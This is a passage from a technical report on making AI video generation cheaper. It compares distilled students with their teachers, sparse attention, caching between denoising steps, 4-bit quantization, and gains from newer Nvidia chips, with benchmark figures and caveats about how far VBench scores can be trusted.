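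Recorded runs from an ordinary teacher are poorly suited to preparing the student, because the teacher's early frames depend on later frames that the student cannot see. *Causal Forcing* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares the student with runs in which no frame depends on later ones, and then applies DMD. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colours can still drift and pictures can still blur in models that train on their own output, so the mismatch with real footage was not the only cause.

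By late 2026, these methods could generate much longer clips. *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) tests a model called APEX on three-minute videos, with three denoising passes per chunk.

### Is the student as good as its teacher?

Students often score higher than their teachers on VBench. Zheng and colleagues' four-pass student of Wan2.1-14B scored 84.92, while the original model scored 83.58 with 100 passes. They caution that the higher score does not mean the student is better overall, particularly in variety and physical consistency.

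VBench is also not very sensitive to the damage from distillation. The one-pass version of the same student produced blurry clips but scored 83.02, only 0.6 points below the teacher and the same as the original 1.3-billion-parameter model.

In Wu and colleagues' results, the 14-billion-parameter student's total VBench score is 2.2 points higher than the original's, and 2.1 of those points come from "dynamic degree", the share of clips in which a program detects enough movement. Strangely, the student scores 75.8 on this measure and the original only 42.2. Dynamic degree makes up one thirteenth of VBench's Quality score, so the difference adds 2.6 points to Quality. With the original's dynamic degree, the student would have a lower Quality score than the original (82.4 against 83.4) and almost the same total.

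The student may make livelier clips, which some users would want, but a high dynamic degree is not a sign of a better model. The original Wan2.1-1.3B scores 93.9, more than twice the score of the 14-billion-parameter version, although its VBench total is two points lower. Distillation also does not reliably add motion. Wu and colleagues' small student scores 94.2, about the same as its teacher, while a student trained with DMD but no preparation scores 86.1.

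Extra motion lowers scores on the benchmark's measures of steadiness, since a frozen picture is perfectly steady. The large student scores lower than the original on background consistency (95.5 against 97.8) and motion smoothness (97.6 against 98.7). The two models also used different noise schedules, and only the original had a list of things to avoid, so the number of passes may not fully explain the difference.

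Blind votes are better evidence. Wu and colleagues' student model got 49% of the preferences against the original. In the 2024 study of CausVid, people also rated student and teacher about equally, but with only 87 ratings, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points. A study of that size could miss a difference of 50 Elo points between two models.

In 2026, raters compared 70 pairs of videos, each with one video made by APEX using two passes per chunk and one made by a rival model, S2-Avatar, using three. APEX lost by a net five pairs on motion and by two each on consistency and picture quality, but won by 19 on following instructions. APEX had also lost on motion, by six pairs, when both models used three passes, so dropping the third pass seems to have made little difference to raters. Differences of a few pairs out of 70 could easily be chance, though.

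None of these votes measures a loss of variety, because each compares only one clip from each model. A model could win every vote by making the same excellent clip each time.

Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared variety directly by making five clips per prompt with different students of Wan2.1-1.3B. In the clips from DMD2, an improved version of DMD, objects ended up in similar positions and facing similar ways, while the variety of the rCM clips stayed close to the teacher's. These clips are examples chosen for a figure, not ratings or measurements, but CausVid's developers also reported less variety than in their teacher, and the DMD formula predicts this loss of variety.

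Wu and colleagues' scores are a weaker sign that the student's clips may be more alike. Across five seeds, the VBench total had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the original 14-billion-parameter model and only 0.2 for the student. But the student's clips may just be more even in quality.

Variety affects the total compute used because people discard so many takes. If half of all takes succeed, independently of each other, four takes all fail only one time in 16. If a student model makes nearly the same clip every time, the takes succeed or fail together, so all four fail about half the time. Retrying then wastes part of the compute the student saved, and the user has to rewrite the prompt instead.

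### What distillation costs

Training CausVid took about two days on 64 H100s, or roughly 3,100 chip-hours. At the market rates given earlier for H100-class chips ($2.16 to $7.92 an hour), that costs between $6,600 and $24,000.

The student uses about 206 fewer seconds of chip time per clip than the teacher, so the savings match the chip time spent on training after about 54,000 clips. Users posted more clips than that to Sora's public feed on an average day in early 2026. The training compute is therefore negligible for a large service, and anyone who downloads an open student doesn't have to train it.

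The amount of training varies widely. Zheng and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter Wan student for 10,000 iterations on 64 clips at a time. For the same base model, Wu and colleagues ran warm-up stages of 500 updates each, then a DMD stage of only 200 iterations on 16 clips at a time.

Each DMD iteration takes a lot of memory and time because it uses three large networks: the student, the teacher and one that tracks the student's output. APEX removes the third network and uses the student itself for the tracking. This cut peak memory per chip from 102.7 to 98.2 gibibytes and the time per iteration from 35.9 to 32.6 seconds.

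The 3,100 chip-hours cover one successful run and exclude failed attempts and the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. Developers also have to repeat the distillation for each new base model, so a new model may come out first in its slow form, and a faster student may follow some months later.

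## Savings from making each run cheaper

Distillation cuts Wan2.1-14B from 100 passes to three, but each remaining pass takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. Developers can reduce the computing time of a pass in four main ways: giving the network fewer tokens, skipping most of the attention comparisons, reusing results from an earlier pass, or calculating with shorter numbers. In JetDiffusion, Wu and colleagues combined skipped comparisons with shorter numbers. The average pass fell from 4.88 to 1.28 seconds on a GB300, and from about 32 to 3.6 seconds on an RTX 5090, though the 32-second figure is partly an estimate.

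### Fewer tokens

Wan's autoencoder turns the 77-frame clip into 20 time slices. Suppose a stronger one squeezed it into 10, so that the network had to process 38,400 latent tokens instead of 76,800:

- attention: 4 × 38,400² × 5,120 × 40 = 1.21 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the original 4.83 × 10¹⁵
- weights: 2 × 14 billion × 38,400 = 1.08 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, half of the original
- one pass: 2.28 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, down from 6.98 × 10¹⁵

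Halving the tokens therefore cuts the compute for the whole pass to about a third. Measured times come close to the rule that doubling the tokens quadruples the compute for attention. When Wu and colleagues timed ordinary attention on an RTX 5090 at lengths from 960 to 7,680 tokens, each doubling multiplied the time by 3.7 to 3.9.

LTX-Video, the fastest open model in the H100 measurements described earlier, relies heavily on compression. Each of its tokens covers 32 × 32 pixels over eight frames, eight times as much video as a Wan token.

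Stronger compression loses fine detail. A token that describes eight frames instead of four covers half a second at Wan's frame rate, so fast changes such as splashing water or moving fingers are likely to blur. Stronger compression within each frame mostly harms small lettering, distant faces, hair and fabric. The main network cannot restore such detail because the compressed clips it learns from do not contain it, and the decoder can only fill in something plausible. LTX-Video acknowledges this loss and has the decoder carry out the last denoising step to recover some of the detail. Storing more numbers at each point also helps, but gives the network more to predict for every token.

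A new autoencoder also changes what the tokens represent, so the main network usually needs substantial retraining. Replacing only the decoder is easier. JetDiffusion uses TAEHV, a tiny decoder that takes the same compressed grid as Wan's own decoder. This swap leaves the number of tokens unchanged and saves time only after the last pass. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it changed VBench's Quality score by at most 0.22 points. But VBench doesn't compare the output with an original clip, so it could miss a loss of texture.

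### Why most comparisons can be skipped

For each token, attention gives the values weights that add up to 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SLA*, found that only 8.1% of the weights in a sample from Wan2.1 were above average, while about 45% were less than a hundredth of the average. Leaving out the smallest 45% changed the result of attention by less than 3%, but keeping only the largest 8.1% changed it by about 33%.

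Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar curve on Wan2.1-14B in *LoSA*. Removing 40% of the comparisons lost about 1% of the total share and removing 70% lost about 7%, so later cuts lose more than early ones.

Two practical problems make this difficult. Finding the large shares exactly would require making all the comparisons, which is the work sparse attention is meant to avoid. Chips also process comparisons in rectangular blocks, and a block with one useful comparison takes as long as a full one. In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, two patterns each keep 16 comparisons. With 2 × 2 blocks, the chip makes 16 comparisons for the pattern that lines up with the blocks and 56 for the scattered one.

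### VSA: pool, select, compute

Video Sparse Attention (VSA), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Video Diffusion with Trainable Sparse Attention*, introduced, handles both problems by grouping neighbouring tokens into cubes:

1. **Pooling.** VSA divides the compressed clip into cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 tokens, and averages the 64 queries, keys and values in each.
2. **Selection.** It runs ordinary attention on these averages. For each cube, it then picks the 32 cubes with the highest scores.
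3. **Fine computation.** Each token compares itself with every token in the 32 selected cubes and skips all the others.

The coarse result from the second stage also goes into the output, so a token still receives a rough summary of the whole clip:

**output = G_c × coarse result + G_f × fine result**

G_c and G_f are gates, which the model learns and calculates separately for each token.

In the test on Wan2.1-1.3B, the clip had 23,296 tokens, grouped into 364 cubes of 64. The coarse stage compares cubes with each other, which takes about 132,000 comparisons, against 543 million for full attention. The fine stage compares each token with the 2,048 tokens in 32 selected cubes, about 9% of the full number. The selected cubes held at least 60% of the total attention in most layers and steps, and up to 90% in some, while 32 cubes picked at random would hold about 8%.

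Attention became six times as fast, and generating a clip on an H100 took 18 seconds instead of 31. The attention speedup is smaller than the 11-fold drop in comparisons partly because selection takes time that a FLOP count does not capture. The coarse stage does less than 0.2% as much arithmetic as full attention but takes about 14% of VSA's running time.

Smaller cubes let the model pick out relevant tokens more precisely, but they run less efficiently on the chip. In small test models, blocks of 64 queries by 16 keys gave slightly lower training loss than blocks of 64 by 64, but the attention code ran 2.26 times slower.

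An existing model needs further training to use VSA. Replacing full attention all at once made training unstable, so the developers began with every cube selected and the coarse gate at zero, then gradually reduced the number of selected cubes to 32. Switching to VSA lowered the VBench score by about 0.6 points. The adapted model scored 80.95, while a version that kept full attention and trained on the same clips from the larger Wan model scored 81.57. The original model, which had not trained on those clips, scored 80.18.

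### SLA: a cheap substitute for the remainder

SLA (sparse-linear attention) is designed to skip more comparisons without losing everything they contribute. It uses pooled queries and keys to rank blocks of comparisons, then computes the top 5% exactly, drops the bottom 10%, and uses linear attention for the 85% in between.

Ordinary attention needs a separate calculation for every pair because it passes each query–key product through an exponential function. Linear attention replaces that exponential with a product of two separately transformed lists, φ(q) · φ(k). The order of multiplication can then change:

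**output for query q = φ(q) · H ÷ (φ(q) · Z)**

**H = sum of φ(k) × v over all keys, Z = sum of φ(k) over all keys**

H and Z do not depend on the query, so the program can calculate them once and reuse them for many queries. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square. In SLA, the sums for each block of queries cover only the middle class, and the program builds them from terms it has already calculated. This takes less than 0.5% of the arithmetic of full attention.

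Linear attention isn't accurate enough on its own because H is too small to record which of 30,000 tokens matters to which. H has only 128 by 128 numbers for each of Wan's attention heads (the parallel units that share the work of a layer). SLA works better because the few large shares carry most of that information and the rest form a much simpler pattern. The linear part still doesn't reproduce the skipped results accurately, so a learned layer adjusts its output, and the model trains for 2,000 steps to use the result.

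Tests by Zhang and colleagues on Wan2.1-1.3B support combining sparse and linear attention. SLA scored 83.9 on an automatic measure of technical quality, compared with 82.9 for full attention. Sparse attention alone scored 70.5, even though it kept three times as many comparisons as SLA, and linear attention alone scored 0.1. SLA's attention code ran 13.7 times as fast as the standard code on an RTX 5090. This cut the time spent on attention from 97 to 11 seconds per clip and made generation 2.2 times as fast overall.

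VSA scored only 64.6 in the same tests, which is hard to reconcile with the small loss its own developers measured. The two groups used different training clips and scores, and researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Wu and colleagues' results support the higher estimate of VSA's quality. JetDiffusion, which uses a variant of VSA with larger cubes, lost little quality when it skipped 90% of the comparisons.

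### Where sparse attention gains less

Without retraining, a model can skip much less before quality drops. At the fourth denoising step, LoSA selects the blocks needed to preserve 99% of the total share, then uses the same selection for the rest of the clip. On Wan2.1-1.3B, this makes generation 1.36 times as fast and lowers the VBench score by 0.06 points. Sparse VideoGen2, a more aggressive method that also needs no training, makes generation 1.69 times as fast but lowers the score by 0.45 points. Liu and colleagues used one seed per configuration, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

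They also found that keeping the same fraction of comparisons everywhere, as VSA and JetDiffusion do, works less well in some layers, because some attention heads concentrate on a few blocks and others spread widely. With the same amount of computation, a fixed fraction preserved 96.5% of the total share on average but only 86.6% in the worst layer. Choosing the number of blocks separately for each part of the calculation preserved 99.0% on average and 97.3% in the worst layer.

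JetDiffusion's sparse attention doesn't speed up short sequences, which matters for models that generate a clip in small chunks. For the 14-billion-parameter model's layout on an RTX 5090, it takes 0.257 milliseconds at 960 tokens, compared with 0.055 milliseconds for ordinary attention with 4-bit numbers. The sparse version is faster only from about 3,840 tokens.

*FAST-AR* (Samuel, Tzachor and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse methods designed for whole clips often damage the output of models that generate video chunk by chunk, and sometimes slow them down. In one such model, the largest 30% of comparisons accounted for about 85% of the total attention weight, less than the 93% that Liu and colleagues' figures imply for Wan2.1-14B. FAST-AR merges stored keys that hardly change between frames and uses a fast approximate search to find likely matches. It generates videos several minutes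 long five to ten times as fast on an H100, without retraining.

### Reusing results between steps

In a 50-step run, neighbouring steps repeat much of the same work. Caching stores what the layers added to the clip at one step and adds it again at the next, instead of running those layers.

AdaCache, from Kahatapitiya, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Caching for Faster Video Generation with Diffusion Transformers*, decides how long to reuse a result by measuring how fast it is changing:

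**rate of change = ‖new result − previous result‖ ÷ steps between them**

AdaCache saves compute by reusing the results of a video model's layers across denoising steps. It measures how quickly those results change. The more slowly they change, the more steps it skips before running the layers again. Results change most at the start and end of denoising, so most of the savings come from the middle. AdaCache also recomputes sooner for clips with a lot of motion, so nearly still scenes allow more reuse than busy ones. With AdaCache, the open model Open-Sora generated two-second 720p clips up to 4.7 times as fast.

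TeaCache estimates how much the network's output will change from step to step without running the layers. It tracks the signal that encodes how noisy the clip is, adds up the expected changes, and recomputes when the sum passes a threshold. In *BATMoS*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested TeaCache on CogVideoX-2B. It used the compute of 80 passes instead of 100 and scored 77.01 on VBench, compared with 77.07 for the full run.

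A 2026 successor, D2Cache, also uses how the changes themselves change. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it sped up Wan2.1-1.3B by a factor of 2.33 with a loss of 0.15 points, or by a factor of 2.84 with a loss of 0.41 points.

BATMoS applies the idea to guidance, whose formula can also take this form:

direction = with + (w − 1) × (with − without)

The difference in brackets changes slowly in part of the run. In 20 of the 50 steps, BATMoS therefore reuses an earlier difference and runs the network only with the prompt, which takes 80 passes in total and scores 76.97. Adding a version of TeaCache lowers the work to the equivalent of 62 passes and the score to 76.86. The choice of steps strongly affects the score. Eight ways of allocating 80 passes scored from 72.17 to 76.97, and taking 40 ordinary steps scored 76.32.

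Combining caching with other approximations can increase errors, because a stored error recurs at every step that reuses it. D2Cache alone lost 0.15 points at 2.33 times the original speed. Adding Sparse VideoGen2 raised the speed only to 2.5 times the original and increased the loss to 0.61 points. Adding LoSA instead, which makes smaller errors, gave the same 2.5-times speedup and kept the loss at 0.15 points.

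Caching saves very little on a distilled model. Each of the model's three passes does the work of about 17 ordinary steps, so the result of one pass is a poor substitute for the result of the next. AdaCache also needs two computed results to measure a rate of change, so in a three-step run it could skip only the third pass, which produces the finished clip. Skipping it would make the three passes together at most 1.5 times as fast. BATMoS would save nothing, because JetDiffusion's students make no second pass for guidance. LoSA would not help either, because it runs full attention for the first four steps. Caching is therefore mainly useful for speeding up an existing model without training a student.

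### Shorter numbers

Wan normally stores and multiplies 16-bit numbers. Quantizing them to 8 bits roughly halves the memory for the model's weights and lets a suitable chip multiply faster. Moving to 4 bits can roughly double both gains, but the rounding is much coarser.

In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, a 4-bit number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which multiplies these values to fit the group's range. Including the scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits, so the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model need about 8 gigabytes instead of 28.

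Suppose the largest number in a group is 12. The scale is then 2, and the available values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. A value of 4.9 becomes 4, an error of 18%, and 0.4 becomes 0. With 8-bit integers and the same maximum, the available values are only 0.094 apart, so 4.9 becomes 4.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.38. Because the largest number sets the scale, one unusually large number reduces the precision of all the others in its group. The resulting errors carry through the model's remaining layers and into the next pass.

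Some methods limit the loss of quality from rounding without retraining the model. SVDQuant, for example, moves the unusually large numbers into a small 16-bit calculation that runs beside the 4-bit one. Wu and colleagues avoided extra calculations like this to keep generation as fast as possible, and instead trained the model to compensate for the rounding.

When a model is trained with rounding, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the training program can't calculate which way to adjust the weight. The usual solution is to round when calculating the output but ignore the rounding when calculating the adjustments.

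Wu and colleagues first tried two standard approaches, training the 4-bit model on real videos and training it to match the original model's final prediction. Both restored good-looking clips, but the layout and content drifted away from what the original would have made. That is a poor starting point for the DMD stage, which then has to pull the student back towards its teacher. They had more success with repairing each layer separately:

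**reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖4-bit layer(h) − original layer(h)‖²**

Here h is the layer's input in the original model. Both versions of the layer get the same h, so each layer learns to correct only its own rounding errors, not those of earlier layers. The researchers switch on sparse attention and continue with distillation only after this stage.

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the final VBench total was 82.72 with this preparation and 82.19 when the first stage matched only the final prediction. Totals varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between seeds, so the 0.53-point difference is weak evidence that this preparation is better.

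### How the attention savings combine

Wu and colleagues timed one attention call with each method alone and with both. The sparse versions skip 90% of the comparisons.

| Attention | RTX 5090, 1.3B | RTX 5090, 14B | GB300, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 16-bit | 17.59 ms | 546.95 ms | 79.44 ms |
| Full, low precision | 4.86 ms (3.6×) | 149.83 ms (3.7×) | 45.58 ms (1.7×) |
| Sparse, 16-bit | 3.53 ms (5.0×) | 87.72 ms (6.2×) | 13.88 ms (5.7×) |
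| Sparse, low precision | 0.855 ms (20.6×) | 18.29 ms (29.9×) | 9.98 ms (8.0×) |

If the two gains were independent, together they would make the 14-billion-parameter model 22.8 times faster on the RTX 5090. The measured gain is 29.9-fold. The extra speed probably comes from better software. The 16-bit sparse version used general-purpose code for pooling and combining results, while the final version used code written specifically for those steps.

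On the GB300, multiplying the separate gains would give a 10-fold gain, but the measured gain is only 8.0-fold. Pooling, quantizing and rearranging the data still involve every token, and on this chip they take 45% of the time of a sparse call, about as much as the attention itself. On the RTX 5090 they take 10%. The GB300 was also much faster to begin with, so the same fixed work takes up a larger share of the time. In addition, the GB300 runs only half of the attention arithmetic in 4 bits. The other half uses 8 bits because converting the attention shares to 4-bit numbers would take more time than it saved.

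The effect on a whole pass follows from a formula in Zhang and colleagues' survey:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − α) + α/r + ω)**

α is attention's share of the original time, r is the speedup of attention, and ω is any added work as a share of the original time. In the slower GB300 benchmark mentioned earlier, attention took about 52% of a 6.13-second pass. With r at 8.0 and no added work, the formula predicts a 1.8-fold speedup, and Wu and colleagues measured 1.9-fold. Because attention's share limits the gain, JetDiffusion also has to quantize the multiplications by the model's weights.

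On the RTX 5090, attention took about 87% of the time for a pass in which those multiplications already used 4 bits. Speeding up attention made the pass 7.3 times as fast, although the slower version's time was extrapolated from models with fewer layers.

### What each part costs in quality

Wu and colleagues trained a separate three-step version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model for each combination to see which saving does the most harm. "Direct" means DMD without preparation, and "staged" means the full recipe with layer-by-layer repair.

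| Training | Attention | Multiplication by weights | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Full, 16-bit | 16-bit | 85.98 | 69.56 | 82.69 |
| Direct | Sparse, 16-bit | 16-bit | 85.61 | 72.10 | 82.91 |
| Direct | Sparse, 4-bit | 16-bit | 84.71 | 72.75 | 82.32 |
| Direct | Full, 16-bit | 4-bit | 84.80 | 70.59 | 81.96 |
| Direct | Sparse, 8-bit | 8-bit | 85.25 | 70.68 | 82.33 |
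| Direct | Sparse, 4-bit | 4-bit | 84.33 | 71.05 | 81.67 |
| Staged | Sparse, 4-bit | 4-bit | 85.28 | 72.47 | 82.72 |

Skipping 90% of the comparisons lowers the Quality score by only 0.4 points. Four-bit numbers lower it more, by another 0.9 points when attention uses them and by 1.2 points when only the multiplication by weights does. With everything in 4 bits and no preparation, Quality is 1.65 points below the uncompressed student. The staged recipe recovers more than half of that loss.

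The staged model's total score matches that of the uncompressed student, but its Quality score is 0.7 points lower and its Semantic score is 2.9 points higher. Its Semantic score also varies more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for Quality. The staged model therefore probably still has slightly lower visual quality than the uncompressed student.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the uncompressed student, which did not get the staged training and might have improved with it. Wu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

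Restoring full 16-bit attention in a model that had adapted to sparse attention, without further training, lowered its total score from 82.72 to 81.93. Varying the share of attention skipped between 70% and 90% changed the total score by only 0.1 points for the small model and 0.5 for the large one.

### How TurboDiffusion joins the parts

TurboDiffusion, released in December 2025, combined sparse attention, quantization and distillation about a year before JetDiffusion, with milder quantization and a simpler training process. Zhang and colleagues start two training runs from the same original model. One replaces full attention with SLA and trains the model to use it. The other applies rCM distillation, described earlier. They then add the changes from both runs to the original parameters:

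**merged model = original + (SLA version − original) + (distilled version − original)**

The two runs can proceed at the same time, and neither is affected by the other's errors. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the changes will work well together. Parameters that work for sparse attention over 100 passes may not work over three or four.

Finally, TurboDiffusion quantizes the model's weights to 8-bit integers, with one scale for each 128 × 128 block, and does the same to the numbers passing through the network during generation. SLA runs on top of SageAttention, a library that performs attention with low-precision numbers. TurboDiffusion also rewrites several smaller operations to run faster.

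The TurboDiffusion paper presents only sample frames as evidence of quality. Wu and colleagues, who built the competing system JetDiffusion, tested TurboDiffusion's released 14-billion-parameter model at three steps, using the same clip size as for JetDiffusion. With one seed each, TurboDiffusion scored 80.16 on VBench and JetDiffusion scored 83.78. Each TurboDiffusion pass also took about 2.5 times as long on an RTX 5090. Wu and colleagues' own reproduction of TurboDiffusion, run with four steps, scored 81.57 over five seeds, close to the original Wan's 81.82.

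## What better chips contributed

The savings described so far come from giving chips less or simpler work to do, but the chips have also improved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Run times of unchanged video models have fallen more slowly than that figure suggests, and rising rental prices have cancelled much of the gain for customers who rent their chips.

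### What the 49% measures

Epoch combined sales, prices and specifications for 24 AI chips. For each quarter it calculated:

**performance per dollar = sum of (peak speed × bits per number × chips sold) ÷ sum of (price × chips sold)**

Epoch weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it, with prices in constant 2025 dollars, and fitted an exponential trend to the 12 quarters. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

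The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.49, or 1.7 years. Over longer periods the interval matters a lot:

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Gain over two years | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.3 years | 1.8-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 2.2-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 66% | 1.4 years | 2.8-fold | 12.6-fold |

The five-year gains are extrapolated from three years of data, but a comparison going back to 2016 supports the central figure. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49% a year.

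Performance per dollar depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar in Epoch's data, partly because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

### What smaller number formats add

Nvidia's Volta generation introduced tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small grids of numbers, in 2017. Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-centric generative AI models*, give its peak as 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's generation, Hopper, added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Blackwell added 4-bit. (The A100 could already multiply 8-bit integers, the format that TurboDiffusion uses.)

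| Chip | Generation | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP per second | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta, 2017 | 125 | none | none |
| A100 | Ampere, 2020 | 312 | none | none |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| GB300 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Epoch multiplies speed by the number of bits so that smaller formats don't automatically look better. The H100 scores about 15,800 with both 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) and 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8). But the GB300 scores 40,000 with 16-bit numbers and 60,000 with 4-bit ones. The GB300 and GB200 are equally fast at 16 bits, yet the GB300 is 32% ahead in performance per dollar in Epoch's data, so Epoch almost certainly used the 4-bit score.

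Using the GB300's 16-bit score in Epoch's fit, and leaving every other chip unchanged, lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year and raises the doubling time to two years. The lower rate is a better estimate for a video model that stays at 16 bits.

For a model that tolerates 4-bit numbers, the 49% is too low. Epoch's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Per dollar, the GB300 performs 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100, or 9.3 times as many if the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 still uses 16-bit ones. Whether the larger gain is achievable depends on the model. JetDiffusion needed extra training to recover from the rounding, and Baseten's *Wan 2.2 video generation in less than 60 seconds* reports that 4-bit numbers reduced quality in its tests.

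### The same model on successive chips

A more direct test is to time one model on two chips without changing its settings.

| Model and clip | Older chip | Newer chip | Speedup | Rise in 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 2 seconds, 480p | A100, 170 s | H100, 85 s | 2.0× | 3.2× |
| Wan2.1, 2 seconds, 720p | A100, 523 s | H100, 284 s | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| CogVideoX-2B | A100, 90 s | H100, 45 s | 2.0× | 3.2× |
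| CogVideoX-5B | A100, 180 s | H100, 90 s | 2.0× | 3.2× |
| Allegro, 6 seconds | A100, 48 min | H100, 25 min | 1.9× | 3.2× |
| FastFrames-S, one pass, 480p | H100, 25 ms | B200, 16 ms | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| FastFrames-S, one pass, 720p | H100, 101 ms | B200, 60 ms | 1.7× | 2.3× |

The Wan times come from *One GPU to Rule Them All*, a test by the hosting company InstaSD, and the CogVideoX times come from the developers' model card on Hugging Face, *CogVideoX-2B*. The Allegro row is weaker evidence because the A100 time was reported by a user, adamo1139, in *Expected speed*, and the developer gave the H100 time in reply. FastFrames-S is a fast version of Wan2.1-1.3B that generates a clip a few frames at a time. Chou, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed each of the model's operations on both chips in *FastFrames*.

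In all five comparisons, the H100 was about twice as fast as the A100, well short of the 3.2-fold rise in peak speed. From the A100 to the B200, actual speed rose about threefold, while peak speed rose sevenfold.

The chips also became more expensive. Epoch's data imply that in late 2023 an H100 cost about 2.5 times as much as an A100. At that price, if it works twice as fast, each clip costs about 25% more, counting only the purchase price of the chip. In 2025 a GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100, so a speedup of 1.6 to 1.7 lowered the chip cost of a clip by 10 to 15%. For an unchanged 16-bit model, newer chips have mostly reduced waiting time rather than cost.

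Comparing timings from different groups can be misleading. Wan2.1-14B took 1,875 seconds on an H100 when Delavande and colleagues tested it and 489 seconds on a GB300 when Wu and colleagues did, a 3.8-fold speedup. The GB300's peak computing speed is only 2.5 times the H100's, so better software must account for the rest.

Coignion and colleagues assume in their projections that run time falls in proportion to peak speed. The 720p pass would then take 44 milliseconds on a B200, but Chou and colleagues measured 60. Such projections will probably overstate how much new chips help, unless software comes to use them as efficiently as it uses older ones.

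### Why run times lag behind the peak

The peak describes tensor cores that are always busy, and a real pass also includes work that they don't do. Suppose matrix multiplication takes two thirds of the time on an H100. If a new chip makes that part 2.3 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole pass becomes only 1.6 times as fast. (The two-thirds share is invented, but the result is close to the measured speedup.)

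The exponentials in attention are an example of this other work. Wan2.1-14B calculates about 9 trillion of them in each pass for the 77-frame clip, and bigger tensor cores don't speed them up because exponentials run on separate circuits.

Memory sets two more limits. A model has to fit in the chip's memory, and InstaSD found that chips with 24 gigabytes could not generate 720p video with Wan2.1. Some steps, such as normalization, which rescales each token's numbers, also do so little arithmetic per number that their duration depends on memory speed. Memory speed rose only about 1.6-fold from the A100 to the H100. The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but has the same memory speed, according to the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

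The decoder gained even less than the transformer. Wan's decoder took 408 milliseconds to decode four frames of 720p video on the H100 and 327 on the B200, a speedup of 1.25 times. It has few parameters but works at progressively higher resolutions, up to that of the full picture. The small speedup matters mainly for distilled models, where the transformer's passes no longer take up nearly all the time.

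FastFrames-S started from a model that makes two denoising passes for each group of frames, then a third pass to store keys and values. With Wan's decoder, the 720p timings add up to 711 milliseconds on the H100 and 507 on the newer B200, so the B200 is 1.4 times as fast. Chou and colleagues replaced the third pass and the decoder with small networks that take a few milliseconds each. The totals fell to 212 milliseconds on the H100 and 127 on the B200, making the B200 1.7 times as fast.

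Small pieces of work also leave much of a large chip idle. Chou and colleagues found that generating a few frames at a time gave the B200 too few tokens to keep the chip busy. Rearranging the work and cutting the delays between operations reduced the time for a 480p pass from 41.6 to 16.4 milliseconds with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The time for the 14-billion-parameter model, which keeps the chip busier, fell only from 89.2 to 75.6 milliseconds.

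New chips usually arrive before software that makes full use of them. Baseten wrote new code for Wan2.2's main operations, which made the model 2.6 times as fast on an H100 and 3.2 times as fast on a B200. Baseten reported no loss of quality. The new code therefore raised the B200's speed relative to the H100 by about 23%. If the B200 was 1.7 times as fast as the H100 before the change, as in Chou and colleagues' test, it was about 2.1 times as fast afterward, close to the 2.3-fold difference in peak speed. Both software gains are larger than the gain from either new generation of chips in the table above.

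MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, has made such gains easier to track by adding video generation to its standard MLPerf tests. The test uses Wan2.2 with 20 denoising steps to make 81 frames at 720p, and entrants must reach at least 99% of the reference model's VBench score. In the first round, NVIDIA reported 21 seconds for a single clip and 0.059 clips per second in bulk, or one every 17 seconds. These times are for systems with several chips, so they aren't comparable to the single-chip times above.

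Chip speedups for language models are a poor guide to speedups for video. On Llama 3.3 70B, SemiAnalysis measured 3.5 times as many tokens per second from a B200 as from an H100. Language models write one token at a time and spend much of their running time fetching data, so they benefit more than video models from faster and larger memory.

### Energy efficiency

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. If both ran at maximum power during the 720p pass that Chou and colleagues timed, the H100 would use 71 joules and the B200 would use 60, or 15% less.

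Chung and colleagues measured a median energy saving of 4% for video on the B200, compared with 15% for images and 35% for language models. Individual video results ranged from 8% less energy to 6% more. All chips draw some power regardless of how much work they do, so a partly busy chip wastes energy.

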